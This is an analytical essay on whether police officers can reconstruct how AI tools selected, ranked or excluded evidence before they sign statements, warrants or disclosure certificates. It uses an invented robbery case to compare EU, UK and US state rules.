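# Meaningful human oversight of police AI: can an officer reconstruct how evidence was selected, ranked or excluded?

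## What an officer's signature claims when software has shaped the file

Meaningful human oversight of police AI means that a person reviews what a system has produced and has the information, competence, time and authority to find an error and change the result. In a criminal investigation, this review usually ends in a signature. Police officers sign statements, reports, warrant applications and lists of evidence, and prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers rely on those documents largely because a named person has adopted them. Software now shapes many of these documents by searching phones, putting video frames in order, summarising interviews and writing first drafts. The rules on sign-off, meaning a named person's formal adoption of a document as true, complete or properly prepared, developed around work that people did themselves.

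In an ordinary street robbery in an English town, two men take a woman's phone outside a row of shops. An officer arrives, records the scene on a body-worn camera and interviews the victim. Colleagues collect footage from the shops, arrest a suspect, download about 40,000 messages from his phone and obtain a warrant to search a friend's flat for the stolen phone. By the time the file reaches a prosecutor, the officer may have signed a witness statement, an incident report, the warrant application (in the United States, an affidavit) and a schedule of material the prosecution does not intend to use. The officer asserts something quite different by signing each one.

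### Statements, reports and warrants

In England and Wales, a written witness statement can stand in for oral evidence under section 9 of the *Criminal Justice Act 1967*. The witness must sign it and declare that it is true. In HSE's *Written witness statements*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the declaration begins "This statement is true to the best of my knowledge and belief". The witness makes it knowing that they can be prosecuted for wilfully stating anything they knew to be false or did not believe to be true. The statement is admissible only as far as the same person's oral evidence would be, so it should contain only what the officer could say from the witness box. An officer who signs one therefore claims that it is accurate and based on personal knowledge, but does not claim that it is complete.

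The declaration is poorly suited to text the officer did not write. An officer who signs a machine-written paragraph without reading it does not know it to be false, but it is hard to maintain that he believes it. Exhibits raise a related difficulty. If the officer's statement identifies a printout of search results as an exhibit, the Act treats the printout as though he had produced and identified it in court. This establishes which document it is, but not whether the search found the right man.

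The wording an officer signs on an incident report depends more on the place. California has required an officer's signed verification on reports written with AI since January 2026, and Utah requires a certificate that the author reviewed the record for accuracy, according to Police1's *AI can write the police report. But who defends it in court?*. The Utah certificate claims only that a review took place. An officer who testifies in court makes a broader claim again. "The software does not testify," Eric Atstupenas, general counsel to the Massachusetts Chiefs of Police Association, told police executives in 2026. His point matters most where officers have used force, because a court then wants to know what the officer perceived, and no program can supply that.

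A warrant application commits the applicant to more than either of these. Under *Part 47 Investigation Orders and Warrants* of the 2015 Criminal Procedure Rules, since replaced, the court could not decide an application until the applicant had confirmed on oath or affirmation that its content was true to the best of their knowledge and belief. The applicant also had to confirm, on the same basis, that the application disclosed everything material to the decision, including circumstances that might undermine the application. *Application for search warrant*, the form for warrants under the National Security Act 2023, has the same declaration and includes an undertaking to tell the court of any undermining information that comes to light before the search.

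The application must be complete because the court hears it without the person whose premises the police want to search, and nobody else at the hearing can supply what the applicant has left out. The College of Policing's *Search powers, and obtaining and executing search warrants* therefore tells applicants to include background that might support an innocent explanation for the material they seek. A more senior officer also signs, but under the 2015 rules that officer declared only that he or she had reviewed and authorised the application, which is again a statement about procedure.

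American affidavits also rest on an oath. According to state court decisions cited in the Alameda County District Attorney's *Chapter 34*, a California guide to search warrant affidavits, the oath secures the officer's good faith and makes the officer answerable for falsehoods. Under those decisions, an oath is sufficient if a false statement of probable cause could lead to a prosecution for perjury. That test covers lies much more easily than omissions, because an officer cannot knowingly withhold a message that a search tool never displayed.

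### Disclosure, and the certificate that goes with it

Under the disclosure test, prosecutors in England and Wales must give the defence any material that might reasonably be considered capable of undermining the prosecution case or of assisting the accused. Parliament put the disclosure regime into statute in 1996, after disclosure failures had contributed to several miscarriages of justice. *Modernising the Criminal Disclosure Regime* (Home Office, 2026) sets out this history as part of the government's response to two reviews that favour more use of AI in disclosure.

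The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 (section 23(1)) Code of Practice* (2020) sets out the police side of the regime. Investigators should follow every reasonable line of inquiry, including any that might clear the suspect. They must keep relevant material. Material is relevant if it appears to an investigator, the disclosure officer or the officer in charge to bear on the offence, on a person under investigation or on the wider circumstances, unless it could make no difference to the case. Relevant material that the prosecution does not rely on as evidence is called unused material.

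The disclosure officer examines what the police have kept, lists the unused items on schedules, reveals them to the prosecutor and certifies that they have done so. The Home Office describes two schedules. The MG6C, for non-sensitive items, normally goes to the defence, while the MG6D, for sensitive items, does not. The prosecutor then applies the disclosure test.

Suppose the suspect's phone holds a message from his sister, sent on the night of the robbery, complaining that he has been asleep on her sofa since eight. The prosecution is unlikely to rely on it. The message is relevant and unused, and it plainly meets the disclosure test, whatever the police think of her honesty.

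Under the Ministry of Justice code, the disclosure officer handling that phone certifies that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, all relevant material retained and made available to them has gone to the prosecutor. If the officer thinks nothing meets the disclosure test, the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) *Disclosure Manual* has them make a stronger statement, that their review covered "all the relevant material" the police had kept and given them, and that nothing in it meets the test. The CPS's *National Disclosure Standards 2018* added a certificate for every case, whatever the expected plea, stating that, to the officer's knowledge, they have withheld nothing that would help the accused prepare a defence or apply for bail.

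These are claims of completeness and procedure, and they are harder to rely on when software filters material before anyone reviews it. Under the code, material is relevant when it *appears* so to one of three people. If a program sets the sister's message aside before any of them sees it, it can't appear relevant to them. Read literally, the certificate could then be true even though the defence loses its alibi. That reading defeats the purpose of the certificate, which the CPS describes as an assurance that the team has identified, considered and revealed all relevant material. It is also hard to reconcile with the duty to pursue lines of inquiry that point away from the suspect.

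Bulk listing raises the same problem. The code allows a disclosure officer to list large quantities of material as a block under a generic title, provided that any item that might meet the disclosure test is listed separately. An officer who lists 39,400 messages as "remaining phone data" is therefore claiming, in effect, that none of them needed a separate entry.

The counterpart in the United States is the Brady duty, which the Supreme Court established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). The prosecution must hand over evidence that is favourable to the accused and material to guilt or punishment. The Court held in *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995) that the duty covers such evidence even when only the police know about it.

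### What software does to the file

*Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identifies 15 policing tasks for tools built on large language models (LLMs). LLMs are trained on text to produce likely continuations, and can draft, summarise, translate and label documents. Many of the tools are already in trials. Together with older search and matching software, they affect a file in five ways.

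*Selecting* means picking the items that meet a condition out of a larger collection, as when an officer searches hours of footage for "person on a bicycle" and gets back a set of frames.

*Ranking* means putting items in order by a score. In video summarisation, one of the tasks in the paper, a model turns body-worn footage into captions and then assesses how important each frame is. Ranking leaves every item available, but if an officer has one day for the robbery suspect's phone and reads only the first 600 messages, the ranking has in effect excluded the rest.

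*Excluding* means keeping items from the person who reviews the file. It often results from selecting, because the tool doesn't show items below a cut-off score or rank. A tool can also exclude material without any search, for instance by redacting passages or dropping supposed duplicates.

*Summarising* replaces a text or recording with a shorter account, so some loss is intended. *Drafting* produces new text for a person to adopt, such as a chronological witness statement made from an interview transcript, or the case summary that goes to the prosecutor before a charging decision. Transcription and translation belong with drafting because they also produce words that somebody will later treat as the witness's own.

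A single product may transcribe recordings, rank the transcripts, select from that ranking and draft a case summary. The officer who signs the summary may be adopting the software's ranking and selection after seeing only the draft.

### Why an omission is harder to see than an addition

Hertfordshire Constabulary trialled a tool called ADA, which drafted witness statements from interviews. One draft described someone as "a woman of average height and brown hair", but Calder and colleagues report that nobody had described the woman in the interview. The error was bad but visible in the draft, so anyone who had sat through the interview could point to the sentence and ask where it came from.

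In another of their examples, a witness quotes a profanity and the model's built-in safeguards strip it from the transcript. Those exact words may establish the offence, but the remaining text reads well and no mark shows where they were removed.

Additions to a document are easier for a reviewer to find than omissions from it. An addition is a statement that the source material does not support, so the reviewer can look for additions by checking the document one sentence at a time. An omission is something in the source that matters to the case but is missing from the document, and nobody can identify all the possible omissions until somebody has gone through the source. The work of finding additions therefore grows with the length of the document, while the work of finding omissions grows with the length of the source. The difference is tolerable for a two-page statement from an hour's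 interview, but enormous for 40,000 messages.

An addition can be questioned because it appears in the text, but a supervisor or prosecutor who was not at the interview sees a fluent sentence about a woman's height and has no reason to doubt it. Calder and colleagues observe that catching either kind of error in a statement depends partly on what the participants remember.

They also point out, fairly, that people leave things out too, and that where a manual search of the footage would take weeks, a tool that finds some of the cyclists may be better than no search at all. That is a good argument for running the search, but the officer who signs afterwards can still honestly state only that the search returned these frames. To state that no other footage shows the cyclist, the officer would need evidence that the search alone does not provide.

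### Reconstruction, explanation and verification

People who ask whether an officer "understands" what the software did can easily confuse three standards, which are reconstruction, explanation and verification. Reconstruction means establishing from records what the software received, how it processed that input, what it produced and what people then changed. Explanation means saying why the software gave one output rather than another. Verification means checking an output against the original evidence without relying on the software that produced it. The robbery file shows how each standard can be met when the other two are not.

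With reconstruction alone, the force has a log showing that a particular version of the phone tool received 40,000 messages, scored each one against a recorded query, applied a recorded cut-off and displayed 600, of which the officer tagged 35. Anyone can retrace the process from this log, but nobody can explain why the sister's message scored low, and nobody has opened it.

Suppose a force has only an explanation of the tool's output. A simpler tool adds up points for certain words, so the force can show that a message reached the officer because it contained "phone" and the name of the street. That explanation is true, but the force has lost the record of which messages went in and what the officer did with the results. No one has read the rest of the conversation either, which would show that the suspect was talking about a repair shop.

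An officer who only verifies the drafted summary plays the original shop footage and confirms that a man in a red jacket comes in at 21:14, as the summary says. But nobody kept the instructions or the first draft, and nobody knows why the model selected that moment over others.

LLMs make explanations especially risky, because an officer can ask the system for its reasons and will get a confident answer. Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, wrote *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* after police forces in England and Wales were told in 2026 to pause some uses in court work. He warns against relying on the system's answer, because it may be newly generated text rather than a reliable record of how the system produced its first output. The answer cannot replace an audit trail, the preserved and time-stamped record of inputs, settings, versions,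 outputs and human edits.

Thorne also lists questions a defence lawyer might ask: whether the police used AI, what they gave it, what it produced, whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence, what changed, and whether a complete record exists. Nearly all of these call for reconstruction, and one calls for verification. None is about why the model produced the words it did. This is only one writer's list, and a defendant picked out by a face recognition system may well want to know why the system chose them. Still, the list suggests that explaining a model's output, the standard that gets most attention in discussions of AI, may not be the one an officer most often needs to meet when signing a file.

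Which of the three standards an officer must meet before signing probably depends on the document. A witness statement covers a page or two of things the officer saw and heard, and he can check every line against his memory and the recording. A disclosure certificate may cover tens of thousands of items that no one will check one by one. A warrant applicant swears that the application is complete, before a court that hears from no one else.

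## Establishing what the law requires of the person who signs

Legislators have supplemented the older declarations and certificates with rules about the software itself or decisions based on it. Some of these rules require review, meaning that a person looks at an output and can change it. Others require a record of what the system and its users did, an explanation that the police can give to the person affected, or certification, which is a signed assurance that the author has done something or that the contents are true. An officer can satisfy one kind of rule and still fall well short of another.

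### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, reserves its most demanding rules for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these systems by purpose, including several police uses. The EU first planned to apply the rules for Annex III systems from August 2026, then postponed them through a package of amendments known as the Omnibus. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, an online edition of the text, they now apply from 2 December 2027, so the Act's oversight rules do not bind any police force until then.

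Article 14 deals with human oversight. In the version set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, consolidated to July 2026, the company that provides a system must supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output because a machine produced it
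- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt

All five are abilities, so a provider can comply by making review possible, even if every officer who uses the tool accepts every result. Article 26 in turn requires the police to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The article does not mention time, but an officer given one day to review 40,000 messages could reasonably argue that support includes time.

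In the street robbery case, these provisions would mean that the officer knows the general weaknesses of the tool used on the suspect's phone, perhaps that it handles slang badly or ignores voice notes. They would not require anyone to tell him that the tool had set aside the sister's message.

It is also unclear how a regulator would check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight is effective. A checklist could establish that the officer attended a course and that the software has a stop button, but only an experiment could establish whether officers notice the tool's mistakes.

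Article 14 adds a requirement for remote biometric identification, which is identifying people at a distance, for example by comparing a face in the shop footage with a database. The police may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. But the requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A member state can therefore remove the check in law enforcement, where a mistaken identification may lead to an arrest.

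Even where the check applies, it need not be burdensome. Recital 73, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the Act's articles, allows the person operating the system to be one of the two, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. It adds that automatic entries in the system's logs could be enough to record the verifications. Two people who look at a face separately may well catch a false match, but they cannot notice a better match that the system failed to return.

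Even where the exception applies, Article 26 forbids the police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of a biometric search of recorded footage. It also requires them to document each such search in the police file.

The Act's general rules on records are looser. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the police to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A defendant who appeals after two years would have to rely on some other retention rule. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires the log to record at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It does not require the log to record the input for searches that found nobody. A log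 that meets only this minimum could therefore show why the police came to suspect one man but contain little about a failed search for another.

Article 86 gives a person affected by a police decision based on a high-risk system's output the right to obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and EU or national law can restrict the right.

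In *Fundamental considerations for the use of explainable AI in law enforcement* (2025), Zocholl, Stampouli and two colleagues at Europol's Innovation Lab connect this right with the overseer's duty to interpret outputs correctly. They favour wider use of technical explanation methods but concede that no known method is guaranteed to reflect fully how a model works. That limitation may matter less for Article 86 than it seems. An officer with good records can truthfully say, "The program ranked the messages, I read the top 600, and these four persuaded me." That statement describes the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the officer can make it without being able to explain why any one message scored as it did.

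### Whether a message-sorting tool is high-risk at all

These duties apply in the robbery case only if the tool that sorted the suspect's messages is high-risk. Annex III includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence during an investigation or prosecution. This entry seems to cover software that judges whether a video is genuine, but arguably not a tool like this one that ranks messages by relevance, because a message can be relevant without being reliable. The sister's message about the sofa, for example, is relevant even if she is lying.

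A provider whose tool falls within Annex III may still be able to use the exemption in Article 6(3). This covers systems that pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including because they do not materially influence the outcome of a decision. One of its four qualifying conditions is that the system performs only a task preparatory to an assessment. The examples of preparatory work in Recital 53 are indexing, searching, processing text and speech, linking data to other sources, and translating initial documents. This list closely matches what phone-analysis software does, and a summariser would probably count as text processing.

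The argument against exempting such tools is that preparatory work can determine the result. If the tool sets aside 39,400 messages and the officer reads the other 600, the tool has influenced what the prosecutor learns at least as much as a risk score would have. A summary may be the only account of the messages the prosecutor reads.

If Article 6(3) exempts a tool simply because it performs a preparatory task, the tool is exempt however strongly it affects the case. If the tool must also have no material influence, one that can hide an alibi would be hard to exempt. The article applies the exemption where *any* of the four conditions holds, which supports the first reading and so favours the provider. But under that reading the reference to material influence would have almost no effect, which is a reason to doubt it.

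A system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, so the exemption doesn't apply. EU law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or movements. Annex III covers systems that police use to profile people during an investigation. A program that scores each of the suspect's contacts for likely involvement in robberies is almost certainly profiling, while a search for messages that contain a street name probably isn't. Many products can do both.

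The provider makes the initial assessment and must document it. An officer could therefore use a tool for years without knowing that the provider had classified it as preparatory.

### When human review counts as real

The Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, which governs how police in the EU process personal data, already applies, whether or not a system is listed as high-risk. Article 11 requires member states to prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. A law may authorise such decisions if it provides safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention.

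Article 11 offers almost no protection if a decision stops being "solely" automated once one officer clicks "accept". Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union bear on what "solely" means, although neither arose from an ordinary police investigation.

*SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, concerned a German credit agency that calculated the probability that a person would repay a loan and passed the score to lenders. A bank refused a loan to the woman who brought the case. The agency argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to contract with the person. Otherwise, a company could avoid the rule by having one organisation calculate the score and another formally make the decision.

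Zocholl and colleagues take the ruling to mean that the law treats an AI system's suggestions as automated decisions when human input is minimal. That reasonably describes its practical effect, though the Court's wording concerned how heavily the lender relied on the score. The case also arose under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's general privacy law, whose rule on automated decisions closely resembles Article 11.

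A lender who draws strongly on a credit score has at least seen the score, whereas the officer in the robbery case never sees the messages below the cut-off. He relies on the tool completely for those, so the software alone arguably decided to exclude them. Applying the same reasoning to the robbery still takes a further step, because Article 11 applies to decisions that significantly affect a person. A court would have to accept that setting aside one message is such a decision rather than a stage on the way to one. The sister's alibi message is the strongest case for accepting this.

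The June 2022 judgment in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19) gives more detail on the content of the review. A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the rules under which authorities screen airline passenger data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. Automated screening compares each passenger's data with databases and preset criteria. The Court noted that, in 2018 and 2019, individual review had found that at least five out of six people flagged by the automated screening were flagged wrongly. It upheld the EU directive behind the system, but read strict conditions into it.

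A person must review every positive match individually and by non-automated means. Member states must give reviewers clear, precise rules with objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound and non-discriminatory, and reviewers must document their work. If the reviewer's assessment conflicts with the automated result, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's. The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that their opacity might make it impossible to know why a program had flagged someone, so that person could not challenge the result effectively.

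These conditions set the most demanding standard of human review in any of the regimes discussed here, and they also require a record and some explanation. But they are designed around positive matches. A passenger the system doesn't flag boards the plane and has no complaint, whereas an unflagged message in a criminal investigation may help the defence. A standard that requires careful review only of what is flagged would therefore not help the robbery suspect.

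### Meaningful human involvement in the United Kingdom

British police data law is based on the same directive but has since diverged from it. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 used to prohibit police from taking a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless the law required or authorised it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now allows police to take such decisions if they provide safeguards, with tighter restrictions for sensitive data such as health data, ethnic origin or biometrics used for identification.

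The 2025 Act also says that a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that EU law leaves to the courts. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act does not otherwise define "meaningful", although ministers can make regulations about what it covers. A decision is significant if it has an adverse legal effect, or a similarly significant adverse effect, on the person.

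When a significant decision fails the test, the police must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The police can withhold these safeguards in some circumstances, for instance to avoid obstructing an investigation, but must then reconsider the decision with meaningful human involvement as soon as reasonably practicable.

In the robbery case, a prosecutor reads the officer's summary, weighs it against the other evidence and authorises a charge. That decision clearly has human involvement, but the selection of messages behind the summary may have had none. The statutory test concerns involvement in "the taking of the decision", so its result depends on whether it is applied to the charge or to the selection, and the Act does not settle which.

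The same Act weakened a duty to keep records. Police must log when somebody collects, alters, consults, discloses, combines or erases personal data in an automated system. Logs of consultation and disclosure must show the date, the time and, as far as possible, the person's identity. They also had to show the justification until the 2025 Act removed that requirement, which remains in the EU directive. The government argued that an officer who looks up a record improperly is unlikely to enter an honest reason. That is probably right about misconduct, but a recorded reason also helps an honest officer, or a later reviewer, to reconstruct an investigation. If a log records only that someone opened a message thread at 15:40, a reviewer cannot tell from it which line of inquiry they were following. In any case, these logs record access to data and need not include a search tool's scores or its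 cut-off.

Guidance makes more direct demands on the individual. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) says that officers and staff need to know what data a tool's outputs derive from, along with "the associations and correlations it makes". They need this to decide how to use the outputs and to explain those decisions when required. An officer who knows only that the system returned certain items does not meet that standard. The guidance leaves each force to set the level of human oversight for each tool, and it states that officers remain bound by their existing legal and professional duties. Forces have also committed to a national covenant whose principles include transparency and explainability (Nowack, Alrajeh and colleagues, *Towards User-Centred Design of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Law Enforcement*, 2025).

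The College's standard is hard to apply to large language models. An officer can find out which files went into a model, but even its developers may be unable to explain which correlations it relied on. A strict reading of the guidance would prevent officers from using many of the tools that forces are now testing. A looser reading, which requires the officer to know the inputs and the typical errors, is workable and probably what the College intends.

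### Signed reports in California and Utah

Two American states have addressed this through the document the officer signs. California's SB 524 requires every police agency to have a policy for official reports that officers write fully or partly with AI. According to AGORA's archived copy of the law, *California SB 524*, each of these reports must include the name of every AI program used and a statement that AI helped write it. The officer must also sign to verify that they reviewed the report and that "the facts contained in the official report are true and correct".

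Under California's wording, the signer makes a stronger claim than under the English declaration of truth, which covers only the signer's knowledge and belief. The difference could matter when a report contains an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* quotes prosecutors in King County, Washington, who described an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report that referred to an officer who had not been at the scene. Anyone who signed that report under California's wording would have verified a false fact, whether the mistake was careless or innocent.

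California also requires the agency to keep the first draft, meaning the text that AI alone produced, for as long as it keeps the official report. For the same period, it must keep an audit trail that identifies at least the person who used the AI and any video or audio footage used to create the report. EFF, a digital rights group that supported the bill, values the retained draft because it lets judges, defence lawyers and auditors see which parts the officer wrote and which the computer did. Comparing the draft with the official report shows what changed overall, but the law does not require the audit trail to include the officer's individual edits, the instructions given to the model or the software version. The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer cannot simply treat a sentence the officer deleted as something the officer once said.

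The law covers less than its title suggests. Its definition of artificial intelligence applies to systems that draft report narratives from camera footage or audio, or that turn an officer's dictation into an enhanced narrative. That definition does not cover a program that selects messages from a phone.

Utah's law took effect earlier, in May 2025, and covers more documents but imposes lighter duties. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies to any police report or other law enforcement record created wholly or partly with generative AI, meaning software that produces new content such as text or images. The record must carry a disclaimer and the author's certificate of review, but the law does not require keeping the draft or an audit trail. In a later dispute, the certificate may be the only evidence that a review took place.

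Utah nearly went further in 2026. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish which safeguards their AI products offered, which the agencies required, and which employees could switch off. The safeguards listed in the bill included a minimum amount of human editing before an officer could mark a report complete, and a setting that inserts obvious errors into drafts. The bill also provided that an agency's failure to comply would not prevent the use of the resulting evidence. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 28–0 and that the House ended it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause.

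In July 2026 The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* still counted "at least two" states with laws on AI report writing, California and Utah, and found no consistent national framework. Other states have approached police AI differently. CNA (2026), a research organisation, describes Texas as emphasising transparency and due process through public disclosure. A bill before the Virginia General Assembly (2026) defined "covered artificial intelligence" to include any AI that aids an investigation, "including by generating a lead", as well as AI that helps to write reports. Unlike California's definition, Virginia's would cover a message-sorting tool.

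### An officer signs a summary of messages that a tool chose

The table sets out what each regime requires. It separates requirements to disclose that AI was used from requirements to explain how the software affected the result.

| Regime | Review | Record | Explanation | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Trained people able to override the system; two for remote biometric identification, unless the law-enforcement exception applies | Automatic logs, normally kept for at least six months | To the person affected, about the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
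| Law Enforcement Directive | Right to human intervention where a law permits solely automated decisions | Access logs, including the justification | No specific duty in Article 11 | None |
| UK Data Protection Act 2018, as amended in 2025 | Meaningful human involvement, or safeguards afterwards | Access logs, without the justification | Information about significant automated decisions | None |
| College of Policing guidance | Level set by each force for each tool | No case-by-case duty in the monitoring guidance | Officers able to explain how they used the outputs | None |
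| California SB 524 | Officer reviews the report | First draft, name of user, footage used | Notice only | Contents reviewed, facts true and correct |
| Utah SB 180 | Author reads the record for accuracy | None | Notice only | Author has read and reviewed it |

Suppose the tool selects 600 of the suspect's 40,000 messages and an LLM turns them into a two-page summary. The officer reads all 600, corrects two mistakes in the draft and signs. She has worked carefully, and every sentence in the summary is supported by a message, but she cannot tell the prosecutor what was in the other 39,400.

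If the AI Act does not classify the tool as high-risk, Article 14 does not apply to the officer who signs. If it does, the force can still comply as long as she is trained, understands the tool's limits, could have overridden it and has the logs. Understanding those limits should include knowing that the tool misses things, but she can know that about the product in general without knowing what it missed on this phone.

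Article 11 of the directive and the British test are also satisfied if the relevant decision is the charge, because people made that decision. Compliance is in doubt only if a court treats the exclusion of the messages as a significant decision in itself, either by extending the reasoning in *SCHUFA* or by reading the 2025 Act in a similar way.

Utah's law covers the summary because generative AI helped write it, and she can sign the certificate honestly. If she had written the summary herself from messages ranked by a conventional search program, the law would not apply, although the same 39,400 messages would be missing. California's law does not cover the tool in either case. It would apply if she dictated her findings to an AI report writer. The required record would then contain the first draft, her name and any footage used, but no list of the messages she never saw.

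The College of Policing's guidance is harder for her to satisfy. She knows that the summary comes from a phone download and can explain how she used it. But if she has no idea how the tool chose the 600, she lacks part of what the College says she needs. She could fix that by learning what query and cut-off the tool applied, but she might still be unable to tell the prosecutor about the sister's message.

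## Tracing how software selected, ranked and excluded material

To find out how a tool chose 600 messages from a suspect's phone, an officer has to start with the steps that came before the tool scored anything. A technician decided how to copy the phone, somebody set a date range and a list of keywords, and other programs turned recordings into text. Any of these steps can remove an item, and the officer's screen usually doesn't show the removal.

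In an invented example, officers searching the friend's flat in the robbery case seize the friend's phone, which yields 200,000 items, including messages, voice notes, photographs and app records. Filters remove 120,000 of them. A program ranks the remaining 80,000 and shows an officer the top 10,000. Reading them all takes her 20 working days at 500 a day, and the other 190,000 items (95% of the total) go unseen.

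One of the 200,000 items is a voice note that supports the suspect's alibi. A cousin sent it to the friend at 20:50 on the night of the robbery, 24 minutes before the man in the red jacket entered the shop. The cousin says of the suspect, "Deano's kipping at his sister's. He's not coming out."

### What comes off the phone

*A technical look at Phone Extraction*, by Privacy International, describes three general types of extraction. A logical extraction obtains data through the phone's operating system, a file system extraction copies the stored files, and a physical extraction copies the memory itself, which may include deleted material. No single technology can extract all data from all phones.

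*A Practical Guide to Digital Communications Evidence in Criminal Law* (Willis, 2023) explains that logical extraction is the most common method. It may recover only limited app and user data. *Best Practices for Mobile Device Forensic Analysis*, from SWGDE, an American working group on digital evidence, suggests photographing the screen when the software does not support a messaging app. If nobody does this, that app's messages will be missing from the 200,000.

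The law also limits what the police copy. The CPS recommends targeted extraction where possible, so that investigators obtain only potentially relevant data. For phones that victims and witnesses hand over voluntarily, it cites a code of practice under which a full extraction is "highly unlikely" to be necessary and proportionate in most cases. This protects privacy, but it means that an officer's statement about "the phone" may cover only a few weeks of messages from two apps.

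After copying the data, software has to decode it. *A Symbolic-Neural Framework for Context-Aware Evidence Extraction from Mobile SQLite Databases* (Khatiwala, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single phone may contain hundreds of databases and thousands of tables, many of them undocumented. Conventional tools rely on rules about which columns hold each message's sender, time and text. When an update renames a column or changes how the app stores times, the tool can miss records or attribute them wrongly. WhatsApp, for instance, moved its contact identifiers to a different table between the two Android versions the researchers tested.

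### Dates, keywords and duplicates

A date filter depends on the software decoding dates correctly. One photo record in the same study had the creation date 741026721.97. Apple's format counts seconds from the start of 2001, so this means 25 June 2024. A program that counted from 1970, as many systems do, would read it as 25 June 1993. If the robbery happened in 2026, the same mistake would date the cousin's voice note to 1995, and a filter set to the week of the robbery would exclude this alibi evidence.

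Keyword filters search an index of the words in each document, and whether a document matches can depend on small technical rules. In a response to a freedom of information request, the Serious Fraud Office (2025) explained that its former search system treated a full stop next to a word as part of the word. A search for "bribe" missed any document that contained only "bribe." or "bribes". The agency's training covered the problem and showed staff how to search for "bribe*", but two case teams did not know about it. The agency began reviewing past convictions in cases that had used the system. By the time of its response, it had rerun searches in four cases and found nothing that might cast doubt on those convictions.

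Its replacement system had a different fault. Jonathan Fisher's independent review, published by the Home Office as *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), reports that a configuration problem discovered in February 2024 had caused searches to omit documents because of their formatting. At the time of writing, Fisher had heard of no significant new results from the reanalysis. The outcomes are reassuring, but a search with either fault would still have returned a plausible list of documents.

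Even when the software works properly, people are poor judges of how much a keyword search has found. *Autonomy and Reliability of Continuous Active Learning for Technology-Assisted Review* (Cormack and Grossman, 2015) describes an experiment by Blair and Maron in which skilled lawyers and paralegals searched for documents on 51 requests until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. Their recall, the share of all relevant documents that they found, averaged about 20%. Their precision, the share of retrieved documents that were relevant, was about 80%, so the results looked good, and the searchers could not have told from them what was missing.

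English law nevertheless accepts keyword searching. The CPS guidance cites a 2006 judgment in which the Court of Appeal called it "perfectly proper" in a case with more digital material than anyone could read in a lifetime. Under the guidance, the prosecution should invite the defence to suggest search terms, but the disclosure officer makes the final choice. In the robbery case, a defence lawyer would presumably suggest words that don't describe a robbery, such as "sister" and "asleep".

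Duplicate removal usually relies on a hash, a short code that software calculates from a file's contents. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so the software keeps one. The officer still has the content but may not see that two people received the same photograph. Some tools also group items whose similarity is above a threshold that somebody has set, and these could group "He was with me" with "He wasn't with me" because the wording is so similar.

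### Turning recordings and pictures into text

A voice note has no text for a keyword filter to match until software transcribes it. The filter may remove every recording on the phone if it runs before transcription, and if it runs afterwards, its results depend on how accurately the software transcribed the speech.

Calder and colleagues warn that transcription and summarisation tools may not have been trained on local dialect, and could omit or garble references to people, their roles or illegal goods. Some systems use an LLM to correct the transcript, which can introduce more errors if nobody has adapted the model to the task. Suppose the cousin's words are transcribed as "Dean knows keeping at his sister's". A search for "Deano" would miss the note. Even if the note were retained for some other reason, an officer skimming the transcript would have no obvious reason to play the recording.

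Translation creates the same difficulty when investigators search the English version of messages written in another language. Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, asked groups of police, community representatives and academics to rate the risk of AI transcription and translation. One group rated it low, three rated it medium and one rated it unacceptable.

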